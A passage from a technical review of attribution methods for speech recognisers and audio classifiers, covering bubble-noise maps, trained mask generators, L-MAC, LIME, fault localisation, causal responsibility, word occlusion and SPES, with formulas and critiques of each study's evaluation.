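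Trinh and Mandel compared these maps with those of two recognisers. The older one describes its input with Gaussian mixtures, a statistical technique that was standard before neural networks. Its map for "zero" in one sentence covers 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, where there is little speech energy, while the human map for the same word lies below 1,000 Hz. Mandel had already found that such a recogniser identified a sentence only when the overall profile of speech plus noise matched that of the speech alone. Noise in the right place therefore helped the recogniser, so noise was not a neutral replacement value. The map shows where a lack of noise made the mixture match the speech profile, rather than where the recogniser used cues in the speech.

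Trinh and Mandel attribute this behaviour to the recogniser's MFCC inputs, which capture broad spectral shape and can't separate speech from noise. That may be only part of the explanation, because their neural recogniser also takes MFCCs. However, the neural recogniser uses 40 coefficients computed from 40 bands, which is enough to preserve the fine detail.

The neural recogniser's maps are closer to the human maps than the Gaussian recogniser's are. In one of the sentences, for example, the region below 1,000 Hz in "six" is important for both people and the neural recogniser, but not for the Gaussian one. The neural recogniser does not use some cues that people use, such as the change from silence to sound above 3,000 Hz at the start of "two". When it could output any of the 64,000 possible GRID sentences instead of one of eight, one map for "six" included a patch at 5,000 to 8,000 Hz before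 "bin", the first word of the sentence. The researchers call this unreasonable and count it as the recogniser's mistake, but the patch could equally be due to chance, because they applied a threshold of 0.01 at every point.

People and recognisers were tested under different conditions. People heard noise 24 decibels above the speech. For the neural recogniser to get about half the answers right, the noise had to be only 9 decibels above the speech for eight sentences, and at the same level as the speech for 64,000. The researchers also adjusted penalties on the eight sentences until each recogniser chose them about equally often. Some differences between the maps may therefore come from the noise level or from these adjustments. A second experiment used only one sentence, from the AMI collection of recorded meetings. It gave a similar contrast between Gaussian and neural recognisers, and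 swapping in a neural language model hardly changed the maps.

### Checking the maps on 100 sentences

Trinh and Mandel (2020), in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, tested bubble maps with a two-sided version of the deletion test. They first added noise everywhere except in the region that the map assigned to a word, which should leave the recogniser able to identify only that word. They then added noise to that region alone, which should make the recogniser miss that word but still identify the rest of the sentence.

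Let $a_w$ be the accuracy on the word, $a_o$ the average accuracy on the other words, and $e$ the share of the sentence's energy that the noise covers. The score is

$$\text{SSBM} = \underbrace{\frac{a_w - a_o}{1 - e}}_{\text{noise outside the region}} + \underbrace{\frac{a_o - a_w}{e}}_{\text{noise on the region}},$$

with each quantity measured separately in the two tests. The initials stand for "structured saliency benchmark". In an invented case, the region holds 10 per cent of the energy. With noise everywhere else, the recogniser gets the word right 30 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, so the first part is 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5. With noise on the region, it gets the word right 20 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent, so the second part is 0.60 / 0.10 = 6. The total is 8.5.

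The data were 100 AMI sentences that a neural recogniser had transcribed perfectly without added noise. The researchers made 1,000 noisy copies of each sentence, this time with white noise. For comparison, they built a simple map that does not use the recogniser's behaviour under noise. It marks the cells whose energy exceeds a threshold within the stretch of time that forced alignment assigns to the word.

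The bubble maps scored 6.5 and the energy maps 4.7. When noise covered the least important 89 per cent of the energy, the recogniser recognised only 29 per cent of the target words with bubble maps and 22 per cent with energy maps. This suggests that the bubble maps carry some information beyond loudness and timing, but not much.

Several features of the test favour the bubble method, which won, or make its margin uncertain. The evaluation covers speech with white noise, as the bubble method does to compute its maps. The researchers tried 25 thresholds for the bubble maps and 21 for the energy maps, then reported the best score of each on the same 100 sentences. The formula divides by the energy of the region, so a tiny region can score highly on a small difference in accuracy, and the best bubble threshold, $4.64 \times 10^{-8}$, was the third strictest of the 25. The researchers did not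 test any gradient method.

No single threshold suits every word. In the sentence "actually but this makes more sense", the recogniser could identify "but" from the points with p-values below $4.64 \times 10^{-6}$, but it needed all points with p-values below 0.1 to identify "more". Longer words generally needed a larger uncovered region.

The recogniser identified "actually" from a region between 400 and 3,200 Hz where the clean recording has little energy, which Trinh and Mandel call surprising but do not explain. A deletion test cannot distinguish between two possible explanations. The absence of sound at those frequencies may itself be a cue, or the recogniser may be using the outline of the hole in the noise, since where the surrounding noise starts and stops depends on the word.

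### Training a network to place the noise

A program can easily process a thousand copies of a sentence, but a person needs about ten minutes of listening for each recording. Mandel, Yoho and Healy (2014) showed that models trained on people's responses to bubble noise could predict which new mixtures would be intelligible, even with new speakers and new consonants. *Bubble Cooperative Networks for identifying important speech cues* (Trinh, McFee and Mandel, 2018) replaced the random search with a second network, the mask generator.

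The generator takes the clean spectrogram and outputs a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each cell. The mask scales loud noise that is added to the speech, so 1 means full noise and 0 means none. The recogniser then processes the noisy speech. Its weights stay frozen at this stage of training, while the generator learns to add as much noise as possible without spoiling the recogniser's output. The cells the generator leaves clear are the ones it identifies as important.

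Kavaki and Mandel, in *Identifying Important Time-frequency Locations in Continuous Speech Utterances*, extended the idea in 2020 to a recogniser that transcribes whole utterances, a hybrid of CTC and an autoregressive decoder. Their generator minimises

$$L = \lambda_a L_{\text{rec}} \;-\; \lambda_m \overline{M} \;+\; \lambda_e \overline{H(M)},$$

where the bars denote averages over all cells. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recogniser's own training loss, which measures how far its output is from the correct transcript. $\overline{M}$ is the average mask value, so the second term rewards noise. $H(M) = -M \log M - (1-M)\log(1-M)$ is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so the third term pushes each cell towards a clear decision.

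The weights determine how much the recogniser's loss can rise in exchange for more noise. Kavaki and Mandel set $\lambda_a = 0.1$, $\lambda_m = 10$ and $\lambda_e = 2$. If the generator switches another 1 per cent of the cells from no noise to full noise, the second term improves by 0.1. The recogniser's loss has a weight of only 0.1, so it can rise by as much as 1 before it cancels that improvement. With other weights, the same recogniser and recording would give a larger or smaller important region, so the size of that region is partly the researchers' choice.

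### How little speech the masks left

The 2018 system used a very simple recogniser that compared two recordings and decided whether they contained the same word. The words were nonsense syllables such as "ada" and "ata", and there were 960 recordings. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On speakers who were not in either network's training data, the recogniser was right 84.0 per cent of the time without noise and 83.8 per cent of the time with noise on 97.7 per cent of the cells.

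For "ada" and "ata", Trinh and colleagues could compare the masks with human bubble maps. Both mark the area between the first two formants around the consonant. They differ at high frequencies, where the human maps show a tall region and the masks show only a few small ones. The researchers suspect that the height of the bubbles may explain this difference. The generator also left clear patches at the ends of recordings, sometimes where there was no speech energy. These patches might reflect a real cue, since missing energy between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz helps to distinguish /i/ from /u/ and /a/. But the researchers acknowledge that the patches could also result from the generator processing the recording in only one direction.

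Kavaki and Mandel trained their generator on 848 utterances from a small collection of phone numbers, dates and spelled-out addresses, and tested it on another 130. It covered 90.5 per cent of the spectrogram with noise, and the character error rate rose from 11.1 to 13.9 per cent. They describe performance as nearly unchanged, though errors increased by a quarter. Noise over the whole spectrogram gave an error rate of 123.7 per cent (the rate can exceed 100 because inserted characters count), so the 9.5 per cent of cells that stayed clear carried most of what the recogniser needed.

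Most of those cells lie below 1,000 Hz, with a second band around 1,700 Hz and nothing above it. Kavaki and Mandel were surprised to find no region for fricatives or plosives, which human bubble maps show. The loss gives at least two reasons to be cautious about concluding that the recogniser ignores high frequencies.

A mask generator is trained to leave clear the smallest region that is sufficient for recognition. If two cues are redundant, it can hide one and keep the other, and the hidden cue then looks unimportant even if the recogniser normally uses both. The loss also penalises every clear cell equally, and this spectrogram has evenly spaced frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Clearing an /s/ from 4,000 Hz upwards takes half of the cells in each frame, whereas clearing a 250 Hz band around a formant takes about 3 per cent. The loss therefore favours keeping formants over the /s/ when the formants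 are sufficient. On a mel-spectrogram the /s/ would take up a smaller share of the cells, and the map might look different.

### Putting the masks to use

If a mask correctly marks the cells a recogniser needs, adding noise to the other cells should produce good training data, because it varies the sound without obscuring the word. *ImportantAug* (Trinh, Kavaki and Mandel, 2021) tried this with a spoken-command recogniser, which classifies each one-second recording as one of 35 words and does not produce a transcript.

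Their generator's loss encourages noise with a $-\log M$ term instead of $-M$, so the penalty for a cell grows without limit as its noise approaches zero. Two other terms penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring cells in time and in frequency. After training the generator, they froze it and trained the recogniser on the noisy speech.

Training with masked noise cut the error rate on the standard test recordings to 5.00 per cent, from 6.70 per cent without added noise. The fairest comparison is with a recogniser trained at the same noise level but without a mask, which reached 6.12 per cent, so about two thirds of the gain came from the mask. On recordings with speech and noise at equal levels, the error rate was 45.2 per cent without noisy training data, 15.0 per cent with unmasked noise and 13.3 per cent with masked noise. The mask contributed little of the gain on these recordings.

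This is weak evidence that the masks were accurate. During training, the researchers added variety by randomly shifting each mask by up to 937.5 Hz in frequency or about a quarter of a second in time, and half the time they replaced it with uniform noise. Since the benefit survived these shifts, it can hardly depend on the exact cells. They also tried masks that spared a fixed share of the cells, and sparing 1 per cent gave an error rate of 4.94 per cent. Masks that spared random patches, or the loudest ones, might have helped as well, but the researchers report no such comparison.

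### What the generator might learn instead

A trained generator can explain a recogniser's output for a new recording in a single pass, while the bubble method needs hundreds or thousands of runs. But the generator has to be retrained for every recogniser, and the training requires gradients. Kavaki and Mandel had to rewrite their recogniser's feature extraction so that gradients could pass through it to the generator. Because it needs gradients, a mask generator in this form can't be used on a closed commercial system or a person, as the bubble method can. Learned masks thus combine perturbation and gradient methods, since they hide parts of the sound but use gradients to learn which parts to hide.

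A more serious worry is that a generator trained on many recordings may learn where speech energy usually lies rather than which cues the recogniser uses. Voiced speech has most of its energy at low frequencies, in formants that move in familiar ways. A generator that only located such patterns would produce tidy masks and do quite well on its loss, but the masks would reflect almost nothing about the particular recogniser. *ImportantAug* shows a mask for the word "four" that follows the pitch, the harmonics and the outer border of the speech, and a good speech detector would mark the same regions. The three studies compare their masks with clean speech or with uniform noise. A mask that spares the loudest cells would have been a more informative baseline, as it was in the 2020 evaluation of bubble maps. It would also help to train generators for two recognisers known to use different cues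 and compare their masks.

The generator could also go wrong in the opposite way, by exploiting the recogniser. It takes the clean speech as input and can shape the noise, so it might produce a mixture whose overall profile makes the recogniser output the right word. The Gaussian recogniser in the bubble experiments responded to that kind of match even when the noise was random.

Kavaki and Mandel's loss and the *ImportantAug* loss both measure the recogniser against the correct answer rather than its own output. When the recogniser makes a mistake, the mask therefore shows what would help it towards the right word, but does not explain why it produced the wrong one.

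### Listenable maps and gradient methods

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) addressed that problem in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* and also compared trained masks with gradient methods. Their networks sort everyday sounds into 50 classes, so the results concern sound classes, not transcripts.

Their method, L-MAC, trains a decoder that reads the classifier's internal activations and outputs a mask $M$. Here 1 means "keep" and 0 means "silence". The mask applies to an ordinary spectrogram, which a program can turn back into sound, so users can listen to the part that the mask has kept. The decoder minimises

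$$\lambda_{\text{in}} L\bigl(f(M \odot X),\, y\bigr) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{out}} L\bigl(f((1-M) \odot X),\, y\bigr) \;+\; R(M),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the class it chose for the full recording, $L$ measures how poorly its output fits $y$, and $R$ favours small masks. The first term asks that the kept part lead to the same class, and the second that the discarded part not do so. This second requirement changes what happens with redundant cues. If the mask kept only one of two sufficient cues, the other would still give the class away in the discarded part, so the decoder has to keep both.

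The table shows one of several comparisons by Paissan and colleagues, in which they mixed the test sounds with background speech. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for approximating Shapley values. "More confident" is the percentage of recordings for which the kept part alone raised the classifier's confidence, and "Same class" is the percentage for which the kept part led to the same class. The next column gives the average fall in the class score when the kept part is removed, and the last column gives the average mask value.

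| Method | More confident (%) | Same class | Fall after removal | Mean mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 70.75 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 20.37 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Plain gradient | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SHAP | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Keep everything | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |

On test data similar to the training data, without the background speech, the part of the recording kept by L-MAC raised the classifier's confidence in 36.25 per cent of recordings, compared with 8.50 per cent for Grad-CAM and 0.25 per cent for integrated gradients.

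The comparison with Grad-CAM is informative because L-MAC's masks are less than a quarter of the size of Grad-CAM's, yet removing what they keep lowers the class score almost as much as removing the entire recording. The very low scores of the other gradient methods are less informative. The metrics multiply the spectrogram by the map, and a map with an average value of 0.02 or less leaves the classifier with almost no sound. A gradient map can therefore rank the cells well and still work poorly when multiplied with the spectrogram. L-MAC's decoder is also trained with a loss that rewards nearly the same things the metrics measure. A deletion test that removed an equal number of top-ranked cells for each method would have been fairer. Paissan and colleagues ran a related test, removing the top-ranked cells and retraining the classifier, but they compared L-MAC only with random removal.

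"Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers" also tests whether the masks depend on the classifier, by replacing its weights with random values layer by layer. L-MAC's masks soon lost their shape, while Grad-CAM's stayed practically the same. This counts against Grad-CAM but says less about L-MAC, because a decoder that suddenly receives scrambled activations will produce a scrambled mask whether or not the original mask was faithful. Training a new decoder on the randomised classifier would be a better test. If the new masks still outlined the familiar sounds, the decoder would be finding them on its own.

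Fifteen listeners rated the resulting sounds on a scale from 0 to 100. On five new mixtures, L-MAC averaged 64.0 and an earlier method that also trains a decoder averaged 50.8. Further training to bring the masks closer to the original recording raised L-MAC's rating to 66.7. In the test without background speech, the same extra training reduced the share of recordings with higher confidence from 36.25 to 27.12 per cent, so the listeners preferred the less faithful masks.

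## Masking stretches of time: LIME and minimal explanations

Perturbation methods that need only recordings and transcripts can also explain closed commercial services. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used three of them to explain Google's service and two other recognisers. They silenced short stretches of a recording and looked for the smallest set of stretches the recogniser needed to produce an acceptable transcript.

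Each stretch is a block of 512 waveform samples, or 32 milliseconds. The paper calls these blocks frames, although unlike spectrogram frames they do not overlap. A five-second clip has about 156 frames and $2^{156}$ possible subsets, far too many to try, so all three methods rank the frames by importance. They then start from silence and restore frames, most important first, until the transcript is acceptable. The methods differ only in how they compute the ranking.

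Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, had used the same procedure on photographs. They acknowledge that the result is sufficient but not always minimal, because a part restored early may become unnecessary once later parts are back. They expect little such redundancy. A bad ranking can still make the explanation much too large, since an indispensable frame near the bottom is restored only after every frame ranked above it.

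### Fault localisation

Programmers use statistical fault localisation to find bugs. They run many tests and look for lines of code that were active mainly in the tests that failed. For speech, the tests are copies of the recording with random frames silenced. A copy passes if its transcript is still acceptable and fails otherwise. For each frame, the program counts the passing copies in which the frame was audible ($p_1$) or silenced ($p_0$), and the failing copies in which it was audible ($f_1$) or silenced ($f_0$). One of several formulas for turning these counts into a score, known as Tarantula, is

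$$\text{score} = \frac{p_1/(p_1+p_0)}{p_1/(p_1+p_0) + f_1/(f_1+f_0)}.$$

Suppose 50 copies pass and 50 fail. A frame from the /s/ of "soap" is audible in 45 of the passing copies but only 20 of the failing ones, so its score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69. A frame that makes no difference is audible equally often in both groups and scores 0.5. (Sun and colleagues print the formula with passes and failures the other way round, as programmers use it. Applied literally to their counts, it would rank the most important parts last, so their program presumably swaps the two.)

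The method works best with similar numbers of passes and failures. The program therefore silences less after a failure and more after a pass, much as the bubble experiments adjusted the number of holes in the noise.

Wu and colleagues made only 100 copies of each clip, compared with 2,000 per image for Sun and colleagues, and silenced 5 per cent of the frames, so each frame is silent in about five copies. If half of all copies fail, the five copies that silence a frame with no influence have about a 3 per cent chance of all failing. In a five-second clip, about four frames with no influence would then get the same score as a frame whose loss always ruins the transcript.

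### Responsibility

The second ranking method comes from Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*. It scores a stretch of sound by how much else one has to silence before that stretch becomes decisive. A stretch $S$ is a cause of the transcript if there is a set of other stretches, called a witness, that meets two conditions. Silencing the witness, or any part of it, leaves the transcript acceptable, and silencing the witness together with $S$ does not. If the smallest witness contains $k$ stretches, the responsibility of $S$ is

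$$r = \frac{1}{1+k},$$

and if there is no witness, it is 0.

If recognizing a word requires two cues, silencing either one loses the word. No witness is needed, so $k = 0$ and each cue has a responsibility of 1. If the cues are redundant, silencing one has no effect until the other is also silent, so $k = 1$ and each has a responsibility of 1/2. With three interchangeable cues, each has a responsibility of 1/3. Responsibility therefore distinguishes required cues from redundant ones, which Shapley values and integrated gradients do not.

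Chockler and colleagues divide the input into four parts, which gives only 16 combinations to test. They then divide each part with a responsibility above zero into smaller ones. An unlucky division can cut through an important region and give all the parts equal scores. The researchers therefore repeat the process with different random divisions and average the results. Wu and colleagues did so three times per clip. A later version of the image method, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024), keeps the four-way division and renames the score "sufficient responsibility".

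The pseudocode in both the 2021 and 2023 papers omits the condition that silencing $S$ in the copy must change the outcome, although the definitions include it. Without that condition, the untouched recording would count as a copy with $k = 0$, and every stretch would get a responsibility of 1. Reimplementing the method from the definitions avoids this error.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the recogniser's behaviour around one recording with a linear formula. Let $x_i$ be 1 if segment $i$ is audible and 0 if it is silent, and let $f(m)$ be 1 if copy $m$ still gives the original output and 0 otherwise. LIME chooses the weights in

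$$g(x) = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d$$

to minimise

$$\sum_{m} \pi_m \, \bigl( f(m) - g(m) \bigr)^2,$$

where $\pi_m$ is larger for copies that are more like the original. The weight $w_i$ is the score of segment $i$.

Suppose there are two cues, and all four combinations of audible and silent count equally in the fit. The best fit gives each cue a weight of 0.5, whether either cue is enough or both are necessary. Only the constant $w_0$ differs. It is 0.25 when either cue is enough and −0.25 when both are necessary, but it isn't used to rank segments.

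The similarity weights are meant to keep the fit local by giving drastically altered copies little influence. The Edinburgh researchers used cosine similarity for $\pi_m$ in their later study of phonemes. If it is computed from the lists of ones and zeros, a copy with half its segments silent still has a weight of 0.71, so drastic alterations count nearly as much as small ones.

The study of whole transcripts used LIME as its baseline, but the set-up put LIME at a disadvantage. A five-second clip has 156 weights to estimate, and 100 copies give only 100 equations. Many sets of weights therefore fit the copies equally well, and the ranking depends on which set the software chooses.

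### What counts as the same transcript

All three methods need a yes-or-no decision on whether a changed transcript is still acceptable. Wu and colleagues note that many people would accept "I like apple" for "I'd like an apple", even though its word error rate (WER) is 50 per cent. They tried two rules. The strict one required a WER of 0, so any changed word counted as a failure. The lenient one used Sentence-BERT, a network that converts a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and accepted a transcript if its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.5. Both rules compare the new transcript with the recogniser's transcript of the full recording, so the methods can explain incorrect transcripts as well as correct ones, unlike the mask generators trained against the correct answer.

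The researchers applied the methods to 100 clips from Common Voice, using Google's service, Sphinx's baseline model and Mozilla's DeepSpeech. Under the strict rule, the explanations from the causal method covered 92 per cent of the frames on average. This explains little, since it implies that the recogniser needs nearly every frame. It is also unclear whether the transcript really depends on so much of the sound or the ranking is poor. If only eleven frames in a 156-frame clip were indispensable and the ranking were random, the procedure would still restore an average of 92 per cent of the frames before reaching the last of the eleven. The paper reports no random ranking for comparison.

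Under the lenient rule, fault localisation needed 56 per cent of the frames. The causal method needed fewer and LIME the most. The differences were statistically significant on Google's service, and the trend was similar on the other two recognisers.

The choice of rule affects which frames the explanation includes as well as how many. Suppose the recogniser outputs "wash your hands with the soap", and silencing a few frames removes "the". Under the strict rule, those frames belong in the explanation. Under the lenient rule they probably do not, even if the recogniser output "the" because of them. The lenient rule might also allow the loss of a "not", depending on how Sentence-BERT represents the two sentences, so the explanation depends on a second network's measure of similarity. The strict rule has the opposite fault, because it treats one wrong word the same as complete nonsense. Under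 both rules, the explanation applies to the whole transcript and does not show which frames produced which word.

Wu and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of frames in the explanation for Google's service that reappear in the explanation for another recogniser.

| Recognisers and rule | Fault localisation | Causal | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Sphinx, lenient | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
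| Google and Sphinx, strict | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Google and DeepSpeech, lenient | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Google and DeepSpeech, strict | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

(The paper labels both pairs "Google-Sphinx", but its text makes clear that the second is DeepSpeech.)

Consistency is high under the strict rule almost automatically because the explanations are so large, as the authors recognise. If two random sets each cover 92 per cent of the frames, about 92 per cent of the frames in one will also be in the other, so 98 per cent is only a small improvement. They recommend fault localisation with the lenient rule as a compromise, with an average size of 56 per cent and a consistency of 74 per cent. Chance would give about 56 per cent if the explanations for both recognisers were equally large, so the agreement exceeds chance, but part of it may come from silences that no recogniser needs. Their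 conclusion that the two other methods beat LIME on consistency is too generous, because under the lenient rule fault localisation is practically level with LIME and the causal method is clearly below it.

Consistency is also not obviously desirable. Experiments with bubble noise had shown that a Gaussian recogniser and a neural one relied on different parts of the same word, so faithful explanations of two such recognisers should differ.

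Wu (2025) extended the comparison to 1,000 clips from Common Voice and 1,000 from TIMIT in the doctoral thesis *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*. More clips make the averages more reliable, but an explanation's size and consistency do not show whether it is right. Wu points out that there is no standard ground truth to check explanations against.

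### Phonemes with known times

TIMIT offers a partial substitute, because linguists marked by hand where each phoneme begins and ends. According to *Tradition or Innovation* (2024), a comparison of forced-alignment programs, TIMIT contains 6,300 recordings of read American English by 630 speakers, averaging 3.1 seconds each. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023), Wu, Bell and Rajan used the Kaldi toolkit to build a recogniser that outputs phonemes instead of words, and trained it on TIMIT. They then explained its output for one sentence that all 630 speakers had read.

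This time LIME explains each phoneme separately. The program aligns the output for every altered copy with the original output and checks whether the phoneme is still there. LIME then ranks the segments by their effect on that phoneme. The ranking counts as a hit if the segment that the linguists assigned to the phoneme comes first, or among the first three or five.

The researchers tested three versions of LIME. Plain LIME silences random segments anywhere in the recording, using boundaries marked by linguists. The second version silences segments only within a sliding window. The third keeps the window but replaces the hand-marked segments with 70-millisecond slices, close to the average segment length of 78 milliseconds.

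| Ranking | First place | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LIME with a window | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| LIME with a window and equal slices | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Random order of the slices | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Even plain LIME ranks the right segment first far more often than chance, so the method finds roughly where a phoneme was spoken. The jump from 0.49 to 0.86 is harder to interpret, because the recogniser did not change and dividing speech without regard to its sounds should make the task harder.

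Wu and colleagues' explanation is that nearly 40 per cent of the true segments overlap more than one slice, usually two, and a hit on any of those slices counts. (The share should be higher, since a segment longer than 70 milliseconds can't fit inside one slice and the average segment lasts 78. They may have ignored small overlaps.) The easier target barely helps a random ranking, whose top-three figure is 0.12 with slices and 0.09 with the hand-marked segments. It could help LIME much more, because when LIME narrowly misses, it tends to pick a neighbouring stretch of sound, and a slice that straddles a boundary counts as a hit for the phonemes on both sides. A stricter test would count a hit only if most of the top slice lay within the true segment.

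The window also makes the result look better than it is. The researchers introduced it because a distant sound is unlikely to affect a phoneme, so copies that silence only distant sounds waste computing time. But if the program never silences a distant segment, LIME can't rank that segment highly, even if it influences the output. With ten segments in a window around the phoneme, a random ranking would put the true one first 10 per cent of the time and in the top five half the time. The paper's random baseline draws from the whole recording, so it doesn't account for this. The paper also describes the window as sliding across the recording from left to right. In that case LIME does test distant segments, but never together with those next to the phoneme. Both versions assume that influence is local, which raises the hit rate.

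Hand-marked times are only a guide to what the recogniser used. For instance, a faithful map that highlighted the formants before an unreleased /p/ would count as a miss. The hit rate therefore measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the difference. The recogniser often wrote the vowel "uw" where the speaker had said "er", at position 6 or position 34 in the sentence. For female speakers, the segments that ranked highest for this mistake were 7, 8 and 9, all after the vowel at position 6, so perhaps the following sounds had misled the recogniser. For male speakers, segment 34 appeared most often. Wu and colleagues present this as a difference between the sexes that could guide further training. Much of it reflects where the mistakes occurred, since 64 per cent of them were at position 6 for women and 47 per cent for men. A count of errors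 by position would have shown that without LIME.

The authors chose phoneme recognition because it is a simple task. In full speech recognition, a language model and long-range context also affect which words are output, and they see no easy way to determine which stretch of sound a word should depend on. Researchers still applied LIME to Whisper later, and tested how stable LIME's maps are at finer resolution.

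### Hiding whole words

Phonemes are too fine a unit for someone who wants to know why a voice assistant misunderstood a command. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) applied occlusion to whole words, silencing one at a time by setting its samples to zero. A word's score is the resulting drop in the probability of the chosen class. If the start and end of each word are not already known, they come from WhisperX, a program that adds word timings to Whisper's transcripts. The models studied are classifiers that assign a recording to an intent or an emotion, so the results do not carry over directly to models that write text.

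For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", a wav2vec 2.0 model correctly identified an action, an object and a location. The words had these scores:

| Output | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Pastor and colleagues call this explanation plausible and conclude that one can trust the model for this prediction. The highest score in each row belongs to the expected word. But "the" matters slightly more than "Turn" for the action, and silencing "heat" lowers the probability of the bedroom by almost a third. The model may have learned which rooms and objects tend to occur together, or the sudden gap may have disrupted its prediction. Silencing single words can't distinguish between these possibilities.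 It can also miss the importance of words that can substitute for each other, as Pastor and colleagues acknowledge.

To check faithfulness, they progressively silenced the highest-scored words and averaged the fall in probability. For the action, the average fall was 0.619, against 0.294 with random scores. When they kept only the highest-scored words, the probability fell by 0.158, against 0.474 with random scores. The advantage was smaller for emotions, where keeping only the top words lowered the probability by 0.311, against 0.450 for a random choice. This makes sense if part of the emotion lies in the tone of the whole utterance. Both checks replace words with silence, as the method itself does, and random scores are a weak baseline.

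In the master's thesis *Explainable AI for Speech Data*, supervised by Pastor and Koudounas, Gatto (2025) divides the words into phonemes and ranks them by silencing one at a time, with LIME and with SHAP. Smaller units can show which part of a word the classifier needs, but they depend more on accurate timing. Gatto warns that errors in the phoneme boundaries can distort the explanation.

### One score for all frequencies

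Silencing a stretch of time removes every frequency at once. If "soap" disappears from the transcript when the first 100 milliseconds are silenced, the recognition depended on something in that interval. It could have been the high-frequency noise of the /s/, some weaker energy at lower frequencies, or the start of the vowel if the boundary was slightly late. Where a voice and background noise overlap, masking in time doesn't show which of them had the effect.

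Silence can also act as a false cue. A 32-millisecond gap in the middle of a vowel may resemble the closure of a /p/. The gap's abrupt edges can add clicks, and a recogniser could treat a click as the burst of a plosive. A frame might then rank highly because of a cue that the mask introduced.

Pastor and colleagues also altered whole recordings by changing the pitch or speed, or by adding white noise or reverberation. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", noise lowered the probability of the correct location by 0.97 on average, and changes of pitch lowered it by 0.02 at most. Over the whole test set of spoken commands, the average drops in the probability of the action were 0.59 for noise and no more than 0.04 for pitch. These figures depend on how much noise the researchers added and how far they moved the pitch, and there is no common scale for comparing the sizes of the two changes. Since each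 alteration applies to the entire recording, the scores also do not show which moment or frequency band made the difference.

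## SPES: masking spectrogram patches for each output token

SPES (Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-Text Generation) hides small patches of a mel-spectrogram instead of whole stretches of time, and produces a separate attribution map for each output token. Fucci and colleagues designed it for autoregressive models, so it also scores the tokens the model has already generated. They tested it on their own speech recogniser, which has 113 million parameters and a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. They chose this model over Whisper partly because its smaller size made so many runs practical.

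### From patches to scores

SPES divides the spectrogram into patches using SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), an image-processing algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Colour represents energy on a spectrogram, so the borders of the patches tend to follow formants and bursts of noise.

SPES divides each spectrogram three times, into 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. A second of sound has 8,000 cells, so the average patch in the coarsest division covers 20 of them, for example five frames by four frequency bands. For a recording of $d$ seconds and a rate of $\phi$ patches per second, the number of patches is

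$$k = \phi \cdot \min(d,\ 7.5).$$

For recordings longer than 7.5 seconds, the number of patches stays the same and the patches grow. In a 30-second recording, the coarsest division has 3,000 patches of 80 cells each. Fucci and colleagues limited the number of patches because the maps of long recordings got worse without the limit. For recordings longer than 30 seconds, a fixed number of patches scored 7.49 points higher on the deletion test than a growing number.

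The program then makes 20,000 masks. Each mask hides each patch with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others, by setting its cells to zero, which is the mean energy of the utterance in the normalised spectrogram. The recogniser was trained with SpecAugment, which also sets parts of the training spectrograms to zero, so Fucci and colleagues argue that the masked inputs stay close to the training data. The resemblance is limited, though, because SpecAugment blanks a few whole frequency bands or stretches of time, whereas SPES hides about half of the spectrogram in thousands of scattered pieces.

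For each mask, the recogniser receives the altered spectrogram and the original earlier tokens, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Let $P(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ with the full recording and $P_i(v)$ its probability under mask $i$. The impact of the mask is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

$$r_i = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P_i(v)} .$$

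It is zero if the mask changes nothing, and it grows as the distributions move apart. Because the earlier tokens are fixed, one run of the model can provide this number for every token in the sentence.

The score of a cell is the average impact of the masks that hid it. With $M_i$ equal to 1 where mask $i$ keeps a cell and 0 where it hides it,

$$S_{t,f} = \frac{\sum_i r_i \,(1 - M_{i,t,f})}{\sum_i (1 - M_{i,t,f})} .$$

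SPES then normalises each map to z-scores by subtracting the map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Finally, it rescales the spectrogram map and the map over earlier tokens together, so that the lowest score across both becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

### Three cues, one of them irrelevant

To see what this average measures, suppose the score of a word is $S = \min(1, a + b)$ with $a = b = 1$, so either cue is enough for the full score. A third cue $c$ has no effect. Each mask hides each cue with a probability of 0.5. For simplicity, the impact here is the drop in $S$ instead of the KL divergence.

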